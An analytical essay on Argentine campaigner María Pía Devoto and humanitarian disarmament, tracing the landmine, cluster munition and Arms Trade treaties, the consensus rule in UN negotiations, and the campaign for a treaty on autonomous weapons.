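# María Pía Devoto and humanitarian disarmament, from the Arms Trade Treaty to autonomous weapons

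## Who María Pía Devoto is and what humanitarian disarmament means

María Pía Devoto is an Argentine disarmament campaigner who directs the Asociación para Políticas Públicas (APP), a non-governmental organisation. She has worked on small arms, landmines, cluster munitions, the international arms trade and autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Campaigners in these fields call their shared approach humanitarian disarmament, which means limiting or banning weapons to prevent and remedy human suffering rather than to balance the military power of states. These campaigners credit the approach with the 1997 treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines, the 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions (large weapons that scatter many small explosives over a wide area) and, more loosely, the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty (ATT),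 which regulates international transfers of conventional arms. Many of them now want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Devoto belongs to the coalition that campaigns for one.

Most of her public statements concern guns and ammunition. No known text of hers compares the earlier treaties and draws lessons from them for autonomous weapons, so any account of her position on that question has to be reconstructed from speeches, interviews and a short personal profile. She may well share the positions taken by APP or her networks, but that is an inference.

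### From small arms to autonomous weapons

By 2012 Devoto was directing APP and had worked on gun policy in Argentina. UNLIREC's *Forces of Change* (2012), a collection of profiles from the UN's regional disarmament centre in Lima, credits her with work on a registry of confiscated weapons, the law behind a voluntary gun surrender plan, and campaigns about the risks of guns among women and young people. Abroad, she was lobbying for attention to gender in the landmine treaty, the UN's 2001 programme against illicit small arms, and the ATT, which states were still negotiating. In the volume, she described the causes of armed violence as a "lethal cocktail" of injustice, wide social gaps, weapons left over from old conflicts, and new weapons that are easy to get.

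APP's interests are about as broad as Devoto's. IANSA, an international network on small arms, lists them in its membership entry, *Asociación para Políticas Públicas (APP)*, as international security, humanitarian disarmament, arms control and gender. Guns and violence against women have remained a theme. When APP and researchers at the University of Buenos Aires presented a study on this, Devoto pointed out that men use guns to threaten women, exercise power over them and sexually abuse them, as well as to kill them. La Voz's *Un informe relaciona a los femicidios con la portación de armas* reported her comments alongside Supreme Court figures showing that firearms were involved in one in four femicides in Argentina in 2021.

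Devoto gained her most prominent platform through Control Arms, the international coalition that campaigned for the ATT and now monitors it. On 22 November 2021, as a member of its governance board, she briefed the UN Security Council. According to the United Nations' *Political Will Along with Weapons-Control Management Critical in Stemming Illicit Trafficking*, she told the Council that illicit small arms do most damage in communities in conflict zones, where they contribute to abuses, gender-based violence and forced displacement. She also appealed to governments' self-interest by arguing that diverted weapons contribute to crime and terrorism everywhere. Much of the speech was about states breaking existing rules, such as the arms embargo on Libya. UN News' *Arms trafficking, a 'defining factor' in undermining peace* (2021) quotes her conclusion that the Council had the tools but lacked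 "the political will".

Six months later she addressed a UN working group on conventional ammunition on behalf of SEHLAC (the Human Security Network in Latin America and the Caribbean), a group of disarmament campaigners. Her *Declaración al Grupo de Trabajo de composición abierta sobre municiones convencionales* (2022) urged governments to find the weak points in their controls, share information on trafficking, and secure their stocks.

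The main personal source on Devoto and autonomous weapons is *Maria Pia*, an undated profile, evidently from the 2020s, in the "Real Stories" series by Stop Killer Robots. This international coalition campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. In the profile, Devoto says that she has been in disarmament "since…forever" and that she studied political science, international relations and economics. She heard about killer robots from the very beginning, but admits that she did not understand the issue or its implications until she became more involved in the campaign. She came to object that growing autonomy in weapons changes warfare completely and ends in "total dehumanization".

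The profile has limits as evidence. Its questions are about technology in general, and so are the measures she recommends (national ethical principles and national plans, alongside international efforts such as UNESCO's). She doesn't explain how a weapons treaty might come about. She says that her work on landmines and the arms trade came before her work on autonomy, but not that it taught her how to think about autonomy. The directory in Forum on the Arms Trade's *Experts* suggests the same order. It lists her under Latin America, small arms, the ATT, and landmines and cluster munitions, but not under killer robots, a category it applies to many of her colleagues. The entry may be old, however.

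### Weapons judged by their victims

The usual reference on humanitarian disarmament is the work of Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Harvard and Human Rights Watch who took part in the process that produced the cluster munition treaty. Her *Ending Civilian Suffering* (2013) identifies three features of a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Such a treaty absolutely bans a weapon's production, transfer, stockpiling and use. It obliges states to remedy existing harm by clearing contaminated land and assisting victims, and it relies on cooperation to put these duties into effect.

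Docherty contrasts humanitarian disarmament with treaties that rival states make for their own security, chiefly the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That convention also bans a weapon outright, but on her account the major powers wanted it largely because they no longer needed chemical weapons and feared their spread to others. Such a treaty must address the suspicion that a state will cheat to gain an advantage, so any party may demand an inspection on another's territory, and serious cases can go to the Security Council. The landmine treaty has a gentler procedure of questions, replies and, if a meeting of the parties agrees, a fact-finding mission. This reflects the assumption that a state that fails to comply may need money or equipment more than punishment. Docherty calls this approach highly effective and notes that, when she wrote, no party had ever formally invoked the procedure.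 That may also reflect reluctance to confront a fellow member, a possibility raised by a campaigner she cites.

In later work, Docherty describes the approach as people-centred in its process too, with civil society organisations and survivors working alongside governments. This part of the definition gives people like Devoto a role.

Humanitarian disarmament is based on the idea of human security, which dates from 1994 and means the safety and well-being of people, as distinct from the security of the state. In a passage Docherty takes from the *Human Security Report 2005*, advocates of the idea observe that far more people had been killed by their own governments than by foreign armies over the previous century.

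If a government orders 20,000 rifles from abroad, someone concerned with the military balance will ask whether the purchase allows its army to threaten a neighbour. It probably does not, because rifles matter little compared with aircraft and artillery, so on that test there is no reason to stop the shipment. Someone concerned with human security will ask who is likely to be shot, since the rifles could be used to kill many people even if the military balance stays the same. The answer depends on whether the police fire on demonstrators, how well the army guards its depots, whether gangs can buy guns that soldiers steal, and how many of the guns end up in people's homes.

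Devoto reasons in this second way about ammunition. In her 2022 statement, she traced the region's high levels of armed violence to a steady supply of ammunition reaching criminals, state forces that use it unlawfully, people in private quarrels and private security guards.

The distinction is harder to maintain when the danger is a foreign army. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, records that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, all citing national security. A government that fears invasion can argue that mines on the border protect the civilians behind it. The guide counters that a ban also keeps a harmful weapon out of the enemy's arsenal. This works only if the enemy accepts the ban, and Russia, which borders all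 five countries, never joined the treaty.

The ATT fits Docherty's three features only loosely, because it regulates arms transfers for a humanitarian purpose but outlaws no weapon. In *Humanitarian Disarmament* (2023), Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues call it an arms control instrument with a "distinctly humanitarian imperative". A state may not transfer arms if it knows they would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Before authorising any other export, it must assess the humanitarian risk, and it must refuse if it cannot mitigate the risks it finds. By 2023 the definition of humanitarian disarmament had widened to include regulation, with "prohibitions and restrictions" where Docherty had earlier written of absolute bans. The Harvard guide of 2026 lists the ATT among the movement's achievements without qualification.

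In *Questioning the status of the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons* (2021), Christopher Evans questions whether the 2017 nuclear ban treaty is humanitarian disarmament, as most commentators consider it. He agrees that concern for victims drove the treaty. But its preamble appeals to the UN Charter and to "national and collective security interests", and Docherty had treated references to the Charter as a sign that the chemical weapons treaty served states. The landmine and cluster munition treaties contain nothing comparable. Austria, a leading supporter of the nuclear ban, told the negotiating conference that every state would be more secure, and its people safer, if no state had nuclear weapons. Evans finds the checklist for humanitarian disarmament "overly malleable". He also denies that an absolute ban marks a treaty as humanitarian, since the security treaties have such bans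 too.

Docherty's own research supports Evans on this last point, since it shows that the landmine treaty's bans closely follow the wording of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two parts of her test remain: the duty to help victims and clear land, and cooperation in carrying out that duty. Evans accepts both as humanitarian features. It seems best to treat "humanitarian" as a matter of degree, which Docherty partly concedes when she says that the lines between types of treaty sometimes blur. Devoto's Security Council speech is a similar mixture, since it appeals both to displaced communities and to the interest of all states.

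The humanitarian argument is also politically useful to Latin American governments. In the Toda Peace Institute's *Latin America and the Quest for Nuclear Abolition*, SEHLAC member Cesar Jaramillo argues that attention to the human effects of nuclear weapons was critical to the region's involvement in nuclear disarmament and can serve as a rallying point for its states. He accepts that military and economic power still matter, but says the kinds of power that shape disarmament talks have shifted, which helps countries with little military or economic power. Jaramillo was writing about nuclear weapons, and the argument is his, not Devoto's.

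### The CCW and the consensus rule

Governments began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. A Group of Governmental Experts on the subject started work in 2017. The CCW's main text contains general rules on matters such as scope, membership and amendment, while separate protocols limit particular weapons. The first three covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and another on explosive remnants of war in 2003, and they could in principle add one on autonomous weapons. Docherty classes the CCW as a hybrid because its members openly try to balance military against humanitarian considerations.

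They also work by consensus, adopting a decision only if no participating state objects. The argument for this rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. Limits on a weapon achieve most when the states that build and use it accept them, and those states have more reason to negotiate where nobody can outvote them. The nuclear ban offers some support for this argument. Its negotiators could decide by a two-thirds majority, and as Evans records, none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part; of their allies, only the Netherlands did. But the nuclear powers objected to the treaty itself, not just to the voting rule. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. A consensus rule might have brought them into the negotiations, but quite possibly so that they could block any treaty.

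The argument against consensus is that one state can block all the others. According to Docherty, some governments in the 1970s wanted the CCW to ban landmines and incendiary weapons altogether, but the major military powers used the consensus rule to prevent it. Consensus can also produce weak agreements. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is full of phrases such as "as far as feasible". The Harvard guide accuses Russia of abusing consensus to stop progress towards a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and of blocking even discussion of the protocol on incendiary weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, passed a resolution calling on the CCW's members to complete their work on the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and under a consensus rule any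 one of the six opponents could have stopped it.

But the consensus rule can also serve smaller states. In 2011, three years after other states had agreed to ban cluster munitions, the United States and other military powers wanted a CCW protocol that would have permitted some of them indefinitely. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 countries, declared that there was no consensus, and the proposal failed. The rule let smaller states protect a ban they already had, but to obtain one, supporters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties had to leave the CCW. By 2023, Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues were recommending the same course for autonomous weapons.

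## Landmines and cluster munitions: treaties negotiated outside the CCW

### The Ottawa process

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992. Some cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, and others investigated abuses in war. They wanted a total ban on antipersonnel mines, and their first chance came when governments met to revise the CCW's protocol on mines. On 3 May 1996, the governments adopted an amended protocol that still allowed armies to use antipersonnel mines. Each mine had to contain enough metal for a detector to find it, and mines outside fenced and guarded areas had to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Governments could postpone both requirements for nine years.

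Canada then called a conference of governments that wanted to go further. Fifty came to Ottawa in October 1996 as full participants, and 24 more observed. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised most delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. A core group of states, including Austria, Norway, South Africa and Mexico, led the preparations. Austrian diplomats wrote a draft, which governments discussed in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels during the first half of 1997.

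In Brussels, 97 governments signed a declaration in favour of a complete ban. Only governments that endorsed it could take full part in the final negotiations, held in Oslo that September. Negotiators there could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for mines in Korea and the option of a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty.

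The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997. A photograph published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows campaigners giving the chair, the South African ambassador Jackie Selebi, a T-shirt signed by deminers and landmine survivors. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it took effect on 1 March 1999. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time for clearance.

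### The Oslo process

Negotiations on cluster munitions followed much the same course ten years later. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired cluster munitions containing up to four million bomblets, by the UN's estimate, and a large share of them failed to explode. That November, more than two dozen states asked a CCW conference in Geneva for a mandate to negotiate a treaty on the weapon. The United States, Russia and China were among those that would not agree, and the conference settled for further discussions. Norway announced on the closing day that it would start its own negotiations.

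Forty-nine governments came to Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. In Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. Ninety-four signed it that December, and it took effect on 1 August 2010.

Several governments in these talks, including Britain, France and Germany, had cluster munitions and wanted to exempt newer models. Britain defended the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct fuse that was supposed to leave very few duds. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, and two partners studied the M85s used in Lebanon and found that about one in ten had failed to explode. During the Dublin conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave up all of Britain's cluster munitions.

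The final text does exempt weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target, and carries electronic devices that destroy or deactivate it if it fails.

### How the coalitions worked

The M85 study shows why governments listened to campaigners. The campaigns' member organisations had staff in minefields and hospitals, and often knew more than defence ministries about what weapons did after a war. The Cluster Munition Coalition, founded in 2003 on the model of the ICBL, could respond to claims about failure rates with counts of unexploded submunitions found on the ground.

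Survivors also took part. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his arms and legs to a cluster bomblet, became a spokesman for the coalition and addressed diplomats throughout the Oslo process. The effect of such speeches is hard to measure, but the two treaties differ on victim assistance, the subject survivors cared about most. The landmine treaty asks states "in a position to do so" to help victims, while the cluster munition convention requires every party to assist victims on its own territory and to take account of their age and gender. Maritza Chan, a Costa Rican diplomat, later saw campaigners do similar work in the arms trade negotiations. In *The impact of civil society on global efforts*, Chan (2014) quotes Susan Walker, a veteran of the mine campaign, as saying that civil society "brings humanity to the halls of diplomacy".

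Governments wrote the treaties, but campaigners took part in the 1997 Oslo negotiations, where they commented on successive drafts and proposed wording. Meanwhile, national campaigns lobbied ministers, members of parliament and newspapers, so that a delegation that wanted an exception might have to defend it to voters at home.

Once the treaties were in force, the coalitions stayed on to monitor them. Their researchers review governments' reports, press accounts and casualty records, and publish the results country by country. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), published by ICBL-CMC, the organisation that now unites the two coalitions, was the 27th annual edition. Neither treaty has an inspectorate, so this monitoring is the nearest thing they have to independent verification. The monitors also advocate for the bans, although they do publish findings that embarrass members.

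### Latin America, Colombia and Devoto's essay

Latin American governments helped lead both processes. Mexico belonged to both core groups. Peru, which had its own cluster munitions, joined the core group on those weapons and hosted the Lima meeting in May 2007. Costa Rica held a regional conference that September. In December 2023, Peru became the last party to finish destroying its declared stocks, according to a UN news release carried by Publicnow (2024).

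Not every country in the region joined both treaties. Cuba never joined the landmine treaty. Brazil, which has produced cluster munitions, and Argentina, Devoto's own country, stayed out of the cluster munitions convention. Argentina took part in the Dublin negotiations but objected that the text did not go far enough, partly because of the exemption.

Colombia signed the landmine treaty on the day it opened for signature, 3 December 1997, and became a party in 2001, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Colombia Mine Ban Policy* (2022). It passed an implementing law in 2002 and hosted the second review conference, in Cartagena, in 2009. But the treaty binds only states, and guerrillas caused much of Colombia's mine problem, above all the FARC, which fought the government for half a century and made peace in 2016.

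This is the subject of Devoto's main known writing on landmines, an essay she wrote with Camilo Serna Villegas for a May 2018 Forum on the Arms Trade report. According to the forum's profile, *Camilo Serna*, he co-founded the Campaña Colombiana Contra Minas, which is the ICBL's Colombian branch and a member of SEHLAC. According to the report's summary, reproduced by Sanchez (2018) in *Addressing Non-State Actors*, Devoto and Serna noted the treaty's important achievements and then discussed 20 former combatants who had joined a demining group called Humanicemos DH. They argued that perpetrators of armed violence could become agents of reconciliation, and that the group could be a model for other armed groups still active in Colombia.

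Humanicemos grew to about 90 deminers. In the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation's *Mine clearance creates spaces for reconciliation*, an official of the Colombian government's peace office calls the model "worth replicating". The hope that other armed groups would follow looks weaker. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) reports that casualties from explosive devices in Colombia, including remotely detonated ones, rose by 89% in 2024 as armed groups split up and ceasefires ended. The FARC's members took up demining after a peace agreement, and groups that are still fighting have no comparable reason to do so. That limits how far the model can spread, though Humanicemos still shows that former fighters can do this work.

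The essay is about what happens after a ban. It is unclear how involved Devoto was in negotiating either treaty. UNLIREC describes her landmine work up to 2012 as lobbying for attention to gender.

### States that stayed outside

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither treaty, and critics ask what a ban can achieve without the armies most likely to use the weapon. Campaigners reply that a ban stigmatizes the weapon, which discourages even governments that never signed from using it. The cluster munition convention requires its members to add to this pressure. They may fight alongside allies that have not joined, but must make their best efforts to discourage those allies from using cluster munitions.

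Some of the better evidence for this reply comes from an essay by Jeff Abramson, who then managed the coalitions' monitoring (Forum on the Arms Trade, 2018). Two American manufacturers, Textron and Orbital ATK, said they would not make cluster munitions even though American law allowed it. A paper sponsored by Orbital ATK cited the campaign to get banks and investors to withdraw from producers as a business risk. Abramson also reported that 52 armed groups had signed a pledge to give up antipersonnel mines, and that only a handful of states and armed groups still used factory-made ones.

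American policy on landmines is more ambiguous evidence. The United States exported no antipersonnel mines from 1992 until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine, an ally fighting a large war. This restraint began five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the same public campaign may have helped to produce both.

More recent evidence is worse for the campaigners. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them parties to the treaty, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. It also reports evidence of production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania. Researchers recorded at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, one of the highest annual totals they have published. Of the casualties whose status was known, 87% were civilians.

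Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to produce cluster munitions for the United States. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports allegations that Israel had used them in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, but the monitors could not verify these allegations.

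By contrast, Human Rights Watch has found no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the convention since 2008. Many parties had large stocks, so the convention did not attract only countries with no need for the weapons. According to DanChurchAid, 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, and no declared stocks remain. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. This evidence suggests that the treaties did much to disarm their members but less to restrain other countries.

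ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and other unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty. Syria's casualties rose by more than 50% in a year as refugees returned to contaminated land after the war.

Clearing such land depends on money from states inside and outside the treaties. The United States, which had joined neither treaty, was long the largest donor to mine clearance. When it froze foreign aid in February 2025, work on cluster munition remnants stalled in several regions. Even so, *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from MAG, one of the ICBL's founders, records 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 antipersonnel mines destroyed worldwide in 2025.

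### The withdrawals

Until 2025 no state had left either treaty. Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munition convention, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, as Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports. The Lithuanian government argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine.

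Twelve days later Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland announced plans to leave the landmine treaty, and Finland followed on 1 April. All five governments cited the danger from Russia. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and those of Poland and Finland early in 2026. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, this is the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the number of parties fell by four, from 166 to 162.

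The treaty lets a state leave on six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not leave during the war, unlike Russia's neighbours at peace. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would suspend its obligations for the rest of the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls this unlawful because the treaty's prohibitions apply in war as well as in peace, and notes that several states have lodged objections with the UN. *Landmine Monitor 2026* found that Ukraine had used antipersonnel mines.

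Campaigners responded to the five governments partly with public pressure, including a petition that at least 80,000 Europeans signed. They also disputed the military case for the mines. *Do anti personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, concludes that the mines have no place on the modern battlefield. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Mark Hiznay, an editor of *Landmine Monitor*, stressed that clearance can take decades.

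The second argument is stronger. Few people dispute that mines outlast wars, but the armies closest to Russia have concluded that antipersonnel mines are militarily useful. These armies could already lay antivehicle mines, so the dispute is about what antipersonnel mines add, chiefly against infantry and soldiers trying to clear a path. Poland and Finland are acting on that conclusion and plan to manufacture millions of antipersonnel mines between them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

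Some campaigners believe that Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition convention made the later withdrawals from the landmine treaty easier. A press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) quotes a warning that Lithuania's decision had already affected the landmine treaty and could set off "a wider domino effect". The withdrawals did happen in that order, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine could explain all of them without any such effect. No other state has left the cluster munition convention, but the four other countries that left the landmine treaty had never joined the convention.

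## The Arms Trade Treaty: regulation adopted by majority vote

The ATT lets its members go on owning, buying and selling the weapons they had before, unlike the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which each ban a weapon. But exporters have to check each sale and refuse some of them. Supporters also took a different route to the ATT, negotiating it inside the UN under the consensus rule. After failing twice, they took the text to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

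### What an exporter has to check

The treaty covers eight categories of arms, from battle tanks, warships and combat aircraft down to small arms and light weapons. The official text, United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), defines "transfer" to include export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering. Ammunition and parts have their own short articles, and only some of the treaty's duties apply to them.

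Article 6 prohibits some transfers outright, whatever their commercial or strategic benefit. A state may not authorise a transfer that would breach a binding Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo, or its own obligations under other treaties. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.

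Much therefore depends on what counts as knowledge. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) summarises how members say they apply the two articles. Most of those that replied count any reliable information available to them as knowledge, and some also include what they should have known. Other participants argued that only actual knowledge should count. The International Committee of the Red Cross favours the broader definition, with good reason, since a government could otherwise protect a sale by not investigating the buyer.

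If Article 6 does not forbid an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess the risks. It must consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also consider whether anyone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law, or an offence under treaties on terrorism or organised crime. The assessment must take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and of serious violence against women and children. The state then considers measures that might reduce the risks, and must refuse the licence if an "overriding risk" remains.

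The treaty does not define "overriding risk". Some members take it to mean a clear or substantial risk, and others a risk that is more likely than not to materialise even after mitigation. In *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argues for a strict reading, under which a risk is overriding unless mitigation can remove or substantially reduce it. The clinic finds it hard to imagine measures that would do either once a state has identified a clear risk of serious human rights violations.

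Article 11 deals with diversion, in which arms end up with users the exporter never authorised. Exporters must assess this risk and try to prevent it, for example by examining the companies involved, demanding documents or refusing the licence. The article applies to arms but not ammunition.

### A hypothetical licence

Suppose a foreign police force orders 20,000 military rifles and ten million cartridges from a company in a member state. The police have shot demonstrators, several women have accused officers of raping them at gunpoint, and 600 rifles disappeared from a police depot last year.

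Officials in the exporting state begin with Article 6. They find no embargo and no conflicting treaty. The country is at peace, so the shootings are not war crimes, and they would be crimes against humanity only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The officials conclude that Article 6 does not forbid the sale. If the police were massacring villagers in a civil war, and the officials knew the police would use the new rifles in further massacres, Article 6 would require them to refuse the application.

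Under Article 7 the same facts weigh more heavily. Some members class excessive force by police and rape as serious human rights violations. Some also count intimidation by the mere presence of a weapon, so a rifle can facilitate a rape without being fired. The officials ask the buyer to keep the rifles away from riot units and to accept inspections. Suppose they then put the chance of serious abuse at 40%. A government that refuses only when abuse is more likely than not can approve the sale, but one that refuses whenever the risk is substantial would almost certainly turn it down.

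Because of the missing rifles, Article 11 requires the officials to consider whether the new rifles might disappear too. They could insist on a secure depot and a register of serial numbers before anything ships. They have no such duty for the ten million cartridges, but under Article 7 they would still have to consider whether organised criminals could use the ammunition. If they approve the sale and the police shoot more demonstrators before delivery, the treaty only encourages them to reassess the licence.

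### From the consensus rule to a vote

Amnesty International, Oxfam and IANSA launched the Control Arms campaign in October 2003 to gather support for a global treaty (Small Arms Survey, 2014). In June 2006 they delivered the "Million Faces" petition to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general.

In January 2006 Devoto gave a presentation on national gun laws at a conference preparing the first review of the UN's 2001 small arms programme. IANSA's position paper for the conference, *National Regulation of Small Arms* (2006), described a model law, agreed by 16 Pacific states, that requires gun owners to have a licence, a clean criminal record and a genuine reason for owning a gun. The two weeks of talks produced neither a draft text nor an agenda for the review, and the Acronym Institute blamed the "tyranny of 'consensus'". The review failed that summer, and Saferworld, a British peacebuilding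 organisation, reported that the United States was unwilling to endorse further global arrangements. Devoto had worked in a process that a few governments could stop, but she is not on record as drawing a lesson about voting rules from it.

Later in 2006 the General Assembly asked governments for their views on an arms trade treaty, and more than 100 replied, according to UNODA (2013). After further preparatory talks, the Assembly called a negotiating conference for July 2012. The United States insisted that any treaty needed the consensus of all 193 UN members, according to CBS News.

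APP helped prepare South American politicians and officials for that conference. Together with Parliamentarians for Global Action and the Canadian group Project Ploughshares, it organised workshops in Buenos Aires on 29 and 30 March. The Control Arms account is undated, but its reference to negotiations "this July" places the workshops in 2012. Roberto García Moritán, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the UN talks, opened them with a briefing on the rules of procedure and the possible outcomes. Margarita Stolbizer, an Argentine member of parliament, argued that a common standard was needed to keep weapons from criminals, terrorists and drug traffickers. Control Arms does not mention what part Devoto played.

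By 26 July, negotiators in New York had a 12-page draft that most diplomats expected to adopt with minor changes, according to the Arms Control Association. Then the United States said it needed more time. Oxfam's *Lack of Political Courage by Major Players Blamed for Delay in Negotiations* records that Russia, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela also asked for more time. The conference ended without a treaty.

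A second conference met from 18 to 28 March 2013, again under the consensus rule. This time the United States was ready to accept the text, but Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. The United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* describes the hours of argument that followed. Mexico proposed adopting the treaty anyway, arguing that the UN had no real definition of consensus. Syria answered that consensus meant the absence of formal objections, and Russia called Mexico's proposal an "unacceptable manipulation". On behalf of eleven other countries, including Argentina, Britain and the United States, Kenya then proposed sending the text to the General Assembly.

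The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour. Iran, Syria and North Korea, which had blocked consensus, voted against. According to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes' to Arms Trade*, Iran complained that the treaty did not ban arms transfers to foreign occupiers, and Syria that it did not ban supplies to terrorist groups. North Korea objected to exporters judging the human rights of importers.

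Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) reported that Russia and India abstained. China also abstained. Other abstainers, among them Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia, said the treaty favoured exporting states. Their objection had merit, because an importer may supply information for the Article 7 assessment, but the exporter alone decides, and the treaty offers no appeal.

The General Assembly vote overcame the veto, but the consensus rule still shaped the treaty because the draft had been written to satisfy every state. Amnesty International's *UN puts human rights at heart of historic Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) conceded on the day of the vote that the provisions did not fully cover ammunition. If negotiators had been able to vote from the start, they might have produced a stronger treaty, though perhaps without American support.

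Peter Woolcott, the Australian diplomat who chaired the second conference, thought the lack of consensus made little difference. In the United Nations' *Press Conference by President of Arms Trade Treaty Conference*, he accepted that consensus would have improved perceptions of the treaty's legitimacy, but pointed out that the text was the same either way. He called the consensus rule "a real problem". Later events mostly support him, since a government's vote in 2013 was a poor guide to whether it would accept the obligations. China abstained but joined in 2020, while the United States voted in favour and never ratified.

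### Devoto's briefing to the Security Council

When Devoto addressed the Security Council in November 2021, the treaty had been in force for almost seven years. She spoke for the board of Control Arms, so the demands in the speech were the coalition's. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Armas pequeñas* (2021), she moved from the harm in conflict zones to governments' own interests, arguing that tackling trafficking and diversion was in the interest of every state that wanted to promote human, national, regional and international security.

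Devoto thus treated human security and state security as compatible goals with the same remedy. This suited her audience, the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security. *Security Council Open Debate* (Varella and Domit, 2021) reports that Russia considered the subject outside the Council's mandate, and an argument about suffering alone would not have answered that objection. The first article of the ATT combines the same aims, listing peace, security and stability alongside reducing human suffering.

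The two kinds of security can still conflict. If a police force fights traffickers but also shoots demonstrators, supplying it with rifles may make the state safer and some of its citizens less safe. Article 7 is meant for such cases. Devoto mentioned misuse by states, but most of her speech concerned trafficking and diversion, which governments find easier to agree on.

She based her proposals on existing rules, naming six global instruments, including the ATT, and calling for no new one. She welcomed the fact that, with China's accession, three of the Council's five permanent members had joined the treaty. She also wanted the Council to act against those who undermined its arms embargoes, partly through more regular use of secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties that deal with a sanctioned state or group.

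If the tools are adequate, her conclusion that governments lack the political will to use them makes sense. But it also suits governments, because they can accept it without taking on new obligations. In the same debate, the United States said that the Council's body of work was sufficient and that the shortfall lay in national implementation. A lack of will also doesn't explain why states break embargoes. The states that armed the factions in Libya did so because they wanted their side to win. Sanctions might have dissuaded them, but any permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions.

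Some failures also have practical causes. According to the summary published by the United Nations, Costa Rica's delegate said it was unclear whether or how exporters assessed the risk of gender-based violence. A licensing office with no method or data for this assessment needs practical help as well as political will.

### Ammunition after the treaty

In her May 2022 statement for SEHLAC, Devoto discussed ammunition, which the ATT covers only in part, but did not mention the treaty. She noted that most Latin American countries regulate private purchases, and that in Colombia, Mexico, Honduras and Venezuela only the government may trade in ammunition. But she said storage and disposal were not fully regulated. Export controls do little to prevent cartridges from being diverted from a depot years later. She hoped that the UN talks would produce strong political commitments and require effective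 implementation.

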